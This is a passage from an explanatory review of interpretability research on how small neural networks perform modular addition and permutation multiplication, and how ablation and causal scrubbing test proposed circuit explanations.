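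McCracken and colleagues think the looping curves are a by-product of how researchers plot the embeddings. Two principal components plotted against each other form a circle only if they have the same frequency. In a network that added modulo 91, two components with frequency 8 formed a circle, but a component with frequency 8 plotted against one with frequency 35 produced a tangled loop. This explains some of the strange shapes but not the low percentages. Zhong and colleagues test each component separately, so every component in this example would pass. An embedding fails only if a single component mixes frequencies or isn't a wave at all. Mixing can happen without any new algorithm, because principal component analysis can't cleanly separate two circles of equal size. But a component that forms a line needs some other explanation.

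The hidden units give better evidence that most networks use waves. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, without selecting for circular embeddings. They then replaced the hidden units with fitted waves. For a large share of the combinations, all ten networks still answered every sum correctly.

### A template for every network

McCracken and colleagues base their template on what they call *simple neurons*. A simple neuron receives one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, both with the same frequency. Its outgoing weights form a wave that peaks at the sum of its two preferred inputs. For example, in addition on a 12-hour clock, a neuron that responds most strongly to *a* = 8 and *b* = 6 would add most to the score for the answer 2.

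Their model is the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us add 50 and 60 modulo 91 using only their remainders when divided by 7 and 13. Dividing by 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Dividing by 13 leaves 11 and 8, which add up to 19, or 6 modulo 13. The only number below 91 that leaves remainders of 5 and 6 is 19, which is correct because 110 − 91 = 19.

A network could do this with two circles. At frequency 13, numbers that differ by 7 fall on the same point, so the circle has only seven positions, one for each remainder on division by 7. The circle at frequency 7 has thirteen positions. Numbers that share a position form a coset, and the answer is the one number in the right coset on both circles.

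The modulus 59 is prime, so no circle groups its numbers in this way. But at frequency 15, numbers that differ by 4 are neighbours, because 4 × 15 is one more than 59. A unit that responds strongly to 20 will respond almost as strongly to 16 and 24, and a little less to 12 and 28. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an *approximate coset*. They found this pattern in the uniform-attention network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In their template, a network picks a few frequencies, uses units that respond to approximate cosets on each circle, and adds up the scores, so the answer is the number that scores highly on every circle.

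Their formula for the number of frequencies is

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here *n* is the modulus and *m* is the number of frequencies, assumed to be random. If *m* satisfies the inequality, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other answer by more than δ*m*. For *n* = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, *m* must be above 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. The right answer then scores 5, and with probability at least 0.9 every other answer scores below 4.5. For a modulus a hundred times as large, only nine frequencies are needed.

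The formula is partly heuristic because its derivation assumes that all circles count equally and replaces each cosine with a parabola, which exaggerates the gap between answers that are far apart on a circle. In practice, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, up to moduli of several thousand. Zhong and colleagues' uniform-attention network used three main circles. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception, since they use every possible frequency (29 would be the total for modulus 59). Adding an embedding or another hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

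It is less clear whether networks favour exact cosets. With modulus 66, every design that McCracken and colleagues tested learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies. With modulus 91, all frequencies were about equally common across 100,000 networks. The template has also led to work on other groups. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks learn a multidimensional form of the theorem when they add lists of numbers position by position, modulo the same prime.

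The template excludes some methods, such as a lookup table or column addition with carrying. But it doesn't specify how a network gets from the positions of two numbers to the position of their sum, which is the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of points that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is not quite fair to Zhong and colleagues, because breadth-first search visits the points level by level with either data structure, whereas the Clock and the Pizza compute different intermediate quantities.

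The theorem that supports the template is also weaker than it sounds. It shows that simple neurons respond only to approximate cosets. But the numbers on which a wave is positive always form a run of neighbours on its circle, so every such wave satisfies the theorem, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. They also place their template at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes and why, rather than the algorithmic level. Two networks could therefore share the template and still add in different ways.

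### A disc in both designs

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim, about what the ReLU layer receives. A simple neuron receives cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′), where the phases φ and φ′ set its preferred inputs. If the two phases are equal, this is the same as

(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) cos φ − (sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) sin φ

Each unit's phase is fixed, so only the two brackets vary with the input, and they are twice the midpoint's coordinates. The inputs to all the units for that circle therefore depend on only two independent quantities, however many units there are. If we plot these quantities for every pair of numbers, the points fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the units' inputs depend on four quantities, the two coordinates of each number. The points then lie on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one circular direction for each number. An exact Clock would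 instead send every pair with the same sum to the same point, and those points would form a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined one circle in each of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the inputs to the relevant hidden units, and the points formed a disc. A network with concatenated inputs needed four dimensions, each capturing about a quarter of the variation. The disc in the learnable-attention network is the strongest evidence against the original account, because Zhong and colleagues had presented that network as their example of the Clock. If its attention had added the angles, the ReLU layer would have received a circle.

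They also compared many newly trained networks. The main text describes 703 networks in total across four designs, but the appendices describe 703 of each design. For every hidden unit, they recorded which pair of inputs produced the largest response, which shows how closely the unit's two phases match. They used the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far apart the designs were. They did the same for the two older measures.

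| Designs compared | Phases | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learnable attention | 0.034 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Uniform attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Learnable attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Uniform attention and concatenated inputs | 0.199 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Learnable attention and concatenated inputs | 0.172 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

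A second estimate of the phases put the two attention designs 0.021 apart. The caption to the paper's main figure gives slightly smaller distances, 0.024 and 0.018, for the same two comparisons. By any of these figures, the two attention designs have phases much closer to each other's than to those of the concatenated design, although the difference between the two is still statistically significant.

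The older measures, especially gradient symmetricity, still separate the attention designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the distance small in their text but an extremely strong difference in their table. Their better objection is that the scores of individual networks overlap, so you can't always identify a network's design from either measure. Zhong and colleagues' results already suggested this, since they had found the Pizza algorithm in a network with fully learnable attention.

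Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also checked the shapes with Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, a circle 1, 1, 0, and a torus 1, 2, 1. They trained 100 networks of each design with one, two and three hidden layers. In the first layer, networks with either kind of attention mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, and networks with concatenated inputs mostly had those of a torus. In later layers and in the final scores, most had the numbers of a circle or a disc. The apparent discs in the final scores were probably rings, because every one the researchers checked by hand had a hole too small for the method to detect. Any solid shape without holes has the same Betti numbers as a disc, so this test supports the finding about two dimensions but could not establish it alone.

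### Does the reply remove the distinction?

The claim that the Clock does not arise in practice depends on measurement, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' theorem excluding it assumes that each hidden unit receives one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*. That assumption already rules out the products that the Clock needs before the ReLU layer. It holds for most units, but in learnable-attention networks the researchers found a few that also received a wave in *a* + *b*. They concluded that attention does a little of the multiplying, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' network. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that the ReLU layer does most of the multiplying in both designs.

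The new networks had 1,024 hidden units, twice as many as Zhong and colleagues' standard networks. This difference might matter, because greater width had favoured the Pizza algorithm in the earlier experiments. The survey also covered only the two ends of the range of attention rates.

Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by the pattern in its scores rather than by the circuit that produces them. They had proved that any symmetric weighted sum of the two numbers' coordinates contains the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), so many different circuits would produce the same pattern. Their two networks differ by this definition, and the disc doesn't change that. But the pattern is weak evidence of the steps a network takes, because simple neurons can produce either pattern.

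If each unit's two phases are equal and the units are spread evenly around the circle, their total is the Pizza's score, by the integral that Yip and colleagues used. If the two phases are independent, the total becomes a double integral over a full turn of each phase:

∬ ReLU(cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′)) cos(*wc* + φ + φ′) dφ dφ′ = (16/3) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Substituting *u* = *wa* + φ and *v* = *wb* + φ′ shows why. The ReLU then contains only *u* and *v*, and the inputs remain only in the second cosine. The result is the Clock's score without the extra factor, even though the network multiplies no coordinates before the ReLU layer. This supports Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' view that the older measures mainly detect whether the units' phases match. It also explains why networks with concatenated inputs, whose phases can differ, have such high distance irrelevance.

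The clearest difference in intermediate quantities is therefore between networks that add the two embeddings and networks that keep them separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count even these as one algorithm, because the disc is a projection of the torus and both kinds of network map the torus to a circle. But mapping a pair of angles to their sum is the task itself, so every network that adds correctly on circles must do it. The projection also loses information. On a clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc, so only the network with the disc needs a second circle to distinguish them.

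The learnable-attention network doesn't clearly belong on either side. Its ReLU layer receives something very close to a disc, which should make nearly opposite numbers hard to add with one circle. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the numbers. A possible explanation is that the remaining 1 per cent of the variation, including the few units that receive a wave in *a* + *b*, matters most for those pairs, where the midpoint gives almost no signal. To test this, one could remove these units and check whether the network then fails on nearly opposite numbers.

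## How do networks multiply permutations?

The methods proposed for addition start from points on circles. Combining permutations is harder because, unlike in addition, the order matters. Three teams trained networks of the same design to combine permutations of five objects, and they described the algorithm in three different ways. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and concluded that it sorts permutations into cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, traced both findings to a single structure, though that structure accounted for only about half of their networks.

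### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

A permutation of three objects rearranges a row such as ABC. There are six permutations, counting the one that leaves the row unchanged. To multiply two of them, we carry out one and then the other. The order matters. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, while starting with the last two gives ACB and then CAB. Mathematicians write *ab* for carrying out *b* and then *a*.

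Permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. In a product of three members, the result must be the same whichever neighbouring pair we combine first. One member, the identity, must leave every member it is combined with unchanged, and each member must have an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of three, four and five objects form the groups S3, S4 and S5, which have 6, 24 and 120 members. The numbers in modular addition also form a group, called a cyclic group.

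A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S4, the six permutations that keep the fourth object in place form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row also keeps it in place. If we follow each of the six with a swap of the first and fourth places, we get the six permutations that move the fourth object to first place. This shifted copy of the subgroup is called a left coset. The 24 permutations divide into four left cosets of six, one for each place where the fourth object can end up. If we do the swap first instead, we get a right coset, the six permutations that move the first object to fourth place. Each right coset contains the permutations that move a particular object to fourth place.

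The even permutations form another subgroup. We can build any permutation from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps is always even or always odd for a given permutation. S5 has 60 even permutations, and the 60 odd ones form the other coset. Even and odd permutations multiply the way even and odd numbers add, so the product of two odd permutations is even.

### Permutations as matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that the product of two members' matrices is the matrix of their product. The *sign* representation uses 1 × 1 matrices, assigning 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. S3 also has a representation with 2 × 2 matrices. If we put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the plane, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes.

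The same idea works for S5 with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and gives the *standard* representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. It is an irreducible representation, or irrep, because no choice of axes splits its matrices into smaller independent blocks. The 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange a list of five numbers can be split this way, because they leave any list of five equal numbers unchanged. Those lists all lie along one direction, and removing it leaves the standard irrep. S5 has seven irreps, including a *trivial* one that assigns 1 to every permutation.

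The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. In the standard irrep of S5, the trace of a permutation's matrix equals the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The identity therefore has a trace of 4, a single swap has a trace of 2, and a permutation that moves every object has a trace of −1.

### An algorithm that multiplies matrices

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network without attention on 40 per cent of the 14,400 products in S5. An arbitrary symbol stands for each permutation, so the input doesn't show that the task involves five objects. Separate embeddings for the left input *a* and the right input *b* feed 128 hidden ReLU units, which produce a logit for each of the 120 possible answers.

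In their proposed algorithm, the embeddings supply the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) of some irrep ρ. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and the last layer gives each candidate *c* the score

trace of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹) = trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹)

where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. If *c* is the right answer, *abc*⁻¹ is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. With the standard irrep, the right answer scores 4 and any candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 2. The sign irrep can't identify the answer alone, since it gives 60 candidates the same top score, but it can widen the gap between the right answer and half of the wrong ones. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of this algorithm, although it uses standard mathematics. The Clock is a special case, in which each circle is an irrep of the cyclic group and the trace is twice the Clock's score.

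They offered four lines of evidence. First, they compared the logits with the traces for every irrep. The logits had correlations of 0.767 with the standard trace, 0.509 with the sign trace and zero with the others. Together, the two traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only the part they explained reduced the loss on held-out products by 70 per cent.

Second, the same two irreps accounted for almost all of both embeddings and for 94 per cent of the final weights. Third, the hidden units fell into separate groups: 119 for the standard irrep, seven for the sign, and two that never became active. The researchers recovered the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer with almost no error, so the layer contains information about the product. But they had first discarded everything except combinations of the matrix entries, which makes the near-perfect recovery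 less surprising. Only 11.3 per cent of the variation in the standard units came from ρ(*ab*), and most of the rest reflected *a* or *b* alone.

The fourth line of evidence was ablation. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depended on *a* or *b* alone made no difference.

For the sign irrep, the researchers could read the multiplication directly from the units. Four ReLU units can compute |*s* + *t*| − |*s* − *t*|, where *s* and *t* are the signs of the two inputs. This equals 2*st* because each sign is 1 or −1. They expected the standard irrep to work similarly but did not determine how its units multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

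Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. Most learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard. Some learned others, and none learned the six-dimensional irrep. The researchers had expected networks to prefer irreps with small matrices, but the networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the *sign-standard* irrep, whose matrices are the standard ones multiplied by the sign and therefore the same size. Networks trained on six other groups, and transformers trained on all seven, also fitted the general algorithm with varying sets of irreps. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

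### Units that respond to cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of permutations of five and six objects. They noticed that the left input to one hidden unit took only a few distinct values. Permutations in the same coset of a certain 20-member subgroup produced nearly the same value.

The simplest units of this kind respond to signs. One unit receives the sign of *a* minus the sign of *b*. If *a* is even and *b* is odd, it receives 2 and becomes active, so an active unit means the product is odd. If the signs are equal, it receives 0, and if *a* is odd and *b* is even, it receives −2. The ReLU outputs 0 in both cases, so an inactive unit leaves the sign of the product uncertain. A second unit with the opposite weights is active when *a* is odd and *b* is even. Every network had at least two sign units.

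Other units show where individual objects go. Stander and colleagues describe one that responds to whether the product *ab* moves the fifth object to first place. The right input *b* moves this object to some middle place, and the left input *a* brings the object in some middle place to first place. The product moves the fifth object to first place only if these two places are the same. The unit receives one number from each permutation:

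| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from *a*, if it moves the object here to first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from *b*, if it moves the fifth object here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose *b* moves the fifth object to second place, which contributes −2. If *a* then moves the object in second place to first, it contributes 2 and the numbers cancel. If *a* instead leaves the object in first place there, it contributes 4, and the total of 2 activates the unit. The numbers cancel in five of the 25 combinations, exactly those in which the product moves the fifth object to first place.

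In group terms, H1 is the subgroup that leaves the first object in place, and H5 is the one that leaves the fifth in place. The number from *a* depends only on which right coset of H1 contains *a*, and the number from *b* only on which left coset of H5 contains *b*. The two subgroups are conjugate, meaning that relabeling the objects turns one into the other. They share one coset, the permutations that move the fifth object to first place, and the unit's inputs cancel when the product is in it. If the unit is active, the product is not in this coset, and the unit's outgoing weights lower the scores of the candidates there. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pair of object and destination, and together they identify every permutation in S5.

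To find out how common these units are, Stander and colleagues defined the *coset concentration* of a function *f* for a subgroup H:

C(*f*) = (sum of the variances of *f* within each coset of H) / (variance of *f* over the whole group)

The score is zero if *f* has a single value on each coset. Because the formula sums the variances instead of averaging them, an unstructured function scores roughly the number of cosets. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so the researchers could search all of them for the best match to each unit. More than 99.2 per cent of the units scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶. In the unit with the 20-member subgroup, the score fell from 2.96 to less than 10⁻⁵ between training steps 100,000 and 130,000.

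The researchers then removed units that scored above various thresholds. Removing those at 1 or above left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 units and still computed every product correctly. At 10⁻⁷, many networks failed, although the median network still had perfect accuracy with 42 units removed. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on the units that follow cosets most exactly.

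### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication would look the same if the networks used cosets. The logits are the clearest example. The trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹) in the standard irrep is the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus one. Each such object corresponds to a coset, one of 25, that contains both *ab* and *c*. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce the standard trace, apart from a constant, without multiplying any matrices.

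Cosets can also explain why only a few irreps appear in the weights. Any function on a group is a sum of parts that belong to different irreps, much as a sound is a sum of frequencies. Stander and colleagues show that a function that is constant on each coset of a subgroup can contain only certain irreps. When the subgroup consists of all permutations that leave one particular object in place, these are the trivial and standard irreps. The ablations remove the same parts of the network whether it is described in terms of cosets or irreps.

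They could not reproduce two other findings. Except for the sign irrep, they saw no evidence that the embeddings act as a lookup table of matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies those matrices. They also report patterns that matrix multiplication would not predict. Most units have inputs that are nearly constant on cosets, though the entries of a representation matrix could combine in many ways without this property. The outgoing weights of units for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with nearly zero for units whose subgroups were merely conjugate. Units for one ten-member subgroup could belong to either of two irreps, depending on the training run, and still perform the same function. The networks also responded to causal interventions as the coset account predicted.

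This evidence is strong on what single units respond to, but weaker on how the units combine. Wu and colleagues point out that many sets of numbers would cancel on the right coset. Some of these sets would also nearly cancel for other products, leaving a network unable to distinguish the products. The coset account doesn't determine which numbers a network should use or exactly what its outgoing weights should be.

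### Irreps that permute a few vectors

Wu and colleagues supplied the missing details by looking at which combinations of matrix entries the units use. They found that the irreps in a network permute a small set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for the two-dimensional irrep of S3, since each matrix moves every corner to a corner. The five evenly spaced points in four dimensions are a ρ-set for the standard irrep of S5. They extracted the corners of a tetrahedron from the weights of networks trained on S4.

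A complete circuit has a unit for each ordered pair of vectors *u* and *u*′ in the ρ-set. All the units share another fixed vector, *v*. The circuit gives a candidate *c* the score

−Σ (*u* · ρ(*c*)*u*′) × ReLU(*u* · ρ(*a*)*v* − *v* · ρ(*b*)*u*′)

where the sum runs over all pairs and the dot multiplies two vectors to give a number. The first factor is the unit's outgoing weight, and the ReLU contains its two inputs.

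For the standard irrep, the 25 pairs match the 25 cosets, one for each combination of object and destination. Every unit uses the same five values, which the shared vector *v* assigns to the middle places, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table. Each candidate belongs to five of the cosets, one for each object, and apart from a constant the circuit subtracts the outputs of those five units from its score. For the right answer, the two inputs to each unit cancel, so the units subtract nothing. For a wrong answer, the inputs to at least one unit do not cancel. Across the five units, each value occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the units' total inputs add up to zero. Since these totals are not all zero, at least one is positive, and its unit lowers the score. The circuit therefore works without a second unit of opposite sign for each coset.

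The score depends only on *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹, which is the identity when *c* is the right answer. Wu and colleagues call this property *bi-equivariance*, because the circuit respects the group's symmetry in both inputs. The right answer therefore leads the others by the same margin for all 14,400 products. If the circuit's scores were exact traces, every candidate one swap away from the right answer would score the same. With the values in the table, such a candidate scores 2 below the right answer if the two swapped objects occupied neighbouring middle places, and 8 below if they occupied the first and fifth. The trace explains only about 53 per cent of the variation in this circuit's scores, so the logits could help distinguish the two mechanisms.

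Both earlier observations follow from the formula. The number *u* · ρ(*a*)*v* is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(*a*), so each unit belongs to a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The inverse of ρ(*a*) moves *u* to a vector in the ρ-set, and the number depends on *a* only through that vector. The permutations *a* for which this vector is the same form a coset, which explains what Stander and colleagues found.

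Wu and colleagues also prove the converse for each input to a unit, that a function which belongs to a single irrep and is constant on cosets must come from a ρ-set. Neither property is enough alone. The standard trace belongs to a single irrep, but it can't be constant on cosets because only the identity has a trace of 4. A function that is constant on cosets may mix several irreps. For a single input, the new account is therefore equivalent to the two earlier observations together. It adds the relation between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and the shared vector that lets the units work together.

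The size of the ρ-set may also explain why networks learn the standard irrep more often than the sign-standard one. A complete circuit needs *m*² units for a ρ-set with *m* vectors, except for the sign irrep, where two units are enough.

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Units needed | Frequency in 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 | High |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | High |
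| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 | Lower |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 | Lower |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 | Lower |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

The standard and sign-standard irreps have matrices of the same size, but the standard irrep needs 25 units and the sign-standard irrep needs 100. The size of the ρ-set only approximately matches how often networks learn each irrep. Wu and colleagues say that it orders all the irreps by how often they are learned, but Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the three irreps in the "lower" group about equally often. One of these three needs 144 units for a complete circuit, more than the 128 in the network, so the networks that learned it must have used something else, perhaps an incomplete version.

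Of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5, 45 did not fit their explanation, because they either had incomplete circuits that lacked some pairs of vectors or did not use the same *v* in all the units of an irrep. The networks with varying *v* had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. The explanation also did not fit 48 per cent of the networks trained on S4 and 78 per cent of those trained on the even permutations of five objects. All the S5 networks still had units that belonged to single irreps and followed cosets. Wu and colleagues discovered the exceptions when they tried to use their explanation to guarantee the networks' accuracy.

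The structure of single units seems to extend beyond permutations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that similar units arise for any finite group in a simplified network that squares its inputs and trains on the full multiplication table. McCracken and colleagues also see the coset units as a counterpart of the approximate cosets in modular addition.

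Whether this is a known algorithm depends on the irrep. A person would multiply two permutations by following each object through both of them. For example, if the fifth object goes to second place and the object in second place goes to first, the fifth object ends up first. The units for the standard irrep also use the object's middle place, although the network had to learn from 120 arbitrary symbols that there were objects to follow. The network's steps are different, because it compares all 25 combinations of object and destination at once and eliminates candidates. The resemblance disappears for other irreps, such as the first five-dimensional one, whose ρ-set has six vectors that don't correspond to the five objects.

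### Do the networks represent familiar concepts?

People who learn a group also learn general facts about it, such as which element is the identity. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that transformers and simpler networks learn such facts too. They trained the networks on cyclic groups, permutation groups and dihedral groups, which contain the rotations and reflections of regular polygons.

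They found no sign that the networks treat the identity as special. During training, accuracy on products with the identity rose together with accuracy on all other products. They also withheld some elements from training altogether, and no network could reliably predict that multiplying one of these by the identity would leave it unchanged. This fits the mechanisms above, which handle the identity like any other element. The test is also hard, because nothing in training links an unseen element's input symbol to its output symbol.

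The evidence for commutativity, the rule that *ab* = *ba*, was stronger but still limited. Kvinge and colleagues tested it on modular addition. Early in training, when the networks still made many mistakes, they gave the same answer to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* more often than to other pairs of sums with equal totals. Their internal values for *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* were also more alike. When one number was missing from training, the networks still gave matching answers for the two orders more often than chance, but this agreement did not improve with more training. Some of the agreement may come from the transformer's design, which uses the same embedding for a number in either position.

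The researchers trained probes to predict from a network's internal values whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. These probes generally did much better than probes for random sets of the same size. This was true for the even permutations in S5, as we would expect if the networks contain sign units. But in training runs where transformers learned S5 within 20 to 50 passes through the data, the probes could not detect the even permutations, though they could in runs that took more than 100 passes.

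## What tests can show that an explanation is right?

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on S5, the group of permutations of five objects, multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded that such networks sort permutations into cosets. Each team tested its explanation, and both explanations passed. A test can decide between two explanations only if they predict different results, so its strength depends on which wrong explanations would fail it.

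### Correlation

The weakest tests compare a network's values with the values an explanation predicts, without changing the network. Chughtai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.767 between the logits and the standard trace. Any accurate network would show some correlation, because the standard trace is highest at the right answer. A lookup table that scored the right answer 1 and the other 119 answers 0 would have a correlation of 0.37. But the table's scores would also correlate with the traces of the other irreps, at 0.55 for the six-dimensional one, whereas Chughtai and colleagues found that the network's logits correlated only with the standard and sign traces.

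The logits are therefore good evidence that the network doesn't use a lookup table, but they do little to rule out an algorithm based on cosets, because counting shared cosets would produce the same pattern.

There is no natural threshold for how much of the variation a formula must explain. A network only has to rank the right answer first, so the unexplained variation could be harmless noise or come from a different mechanism. Even a nearly perfect fit can be misleading, as it was for the Clock formula in Yip and colleagues' main network.

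### Ablation

Researchers can remove a part of a network in several ways. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the output for a different input. Researchers also choose whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to remove them at every position in a text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

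They then varied these choices for the best-known circuit in a language model, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues removed everything outside their circuit and measured how strongly the rest still preferred the right name:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit only) / (the same difference, full network)

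This score measures only how well the circuit reproduces the network's output, though "faithfulness" can also mean describing what happens inside the network. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent, using mean ablation of whole components at the positions their circuit specified. Resample ablation and ablation at every position each gave lower scores, while removing connections instead of components gave much higher ones. The version that best matches the original hypothesis removes connections at specified positions. Its median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.

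A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 80 per cent, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125. For GPT-2, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores than Wang and colleagues' method, which divides the averages. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many single prompts.

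Miller and colleagues used networks whose algorithm was known in advance to test whether one kind of ablation is correct. The networks were made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program computes, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the compiled network carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another text, so the connection appears unnecessary.

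Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this network to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods used resample ablation, but the reference circuit was based on zero ablation, and all three methods seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the reference circuit as for the methods, and applied every method to connections, all three found the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In GPT-2, a circuit found with zero ablation has to explain why the network outputs a name at all, while one found with mean ablation only has to explain how the network chooses between names.

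An explanation can also score highly and still include unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20 per cent of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the full network.

In the S5 dispute, the choice of method is not the main difficulty, since both explanations point to largely the same weights.

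### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests whether a part matters, but most explanations also state what the part represents. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a way to test such claims by replacing values that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

The researcher first writes down a hypothesis in three parts: a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed algorithm, and a matching between the two. Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the third doesn't affect the output. Part A should represent the same answer for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so we can replace its value on one input with its value on the other. We can't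 do this for part B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. Any part that is unimportant under the hypothesis can take its value from any input.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements at once, choosing at random among the permitted inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. For its first experiment, Redwood Research used a scale on which 100 per cent is the original performance and 0 per cent is the performance after shuffling the correct answers.

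The first experiment used a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the hypothesis also detailed how the first two heads get their information, the test recovered 88 per cent of performance. When it detailed this for the third head instead, the figure was 84 per cent, and when it did so for all three, 72 per cent. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, which give errors more chances to appear.

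The second experiment examined induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, they favour "B". The usual simple explanation recovered only 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer model. An expanded explanation, which let the heads compare three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one and included more routes for information, recovered 86 per cent.

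A wrong hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also miss a mechanism that suppresses a rule of thumb where the rule fails, if the test data include only cases where the rule works.

In the S5 case, scrubbing would also give the coset account credit for details it doesn't explain. To scrub the account, we would replace a permutation's contribution to a hidden unit with that of another permutation in the same coset. This should change little, because most units receive almost the same value throughout a coset. But the network would still supply the value for each coset and the outgoing weights, neither of which the coset account specifies.

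### Interchange interventions

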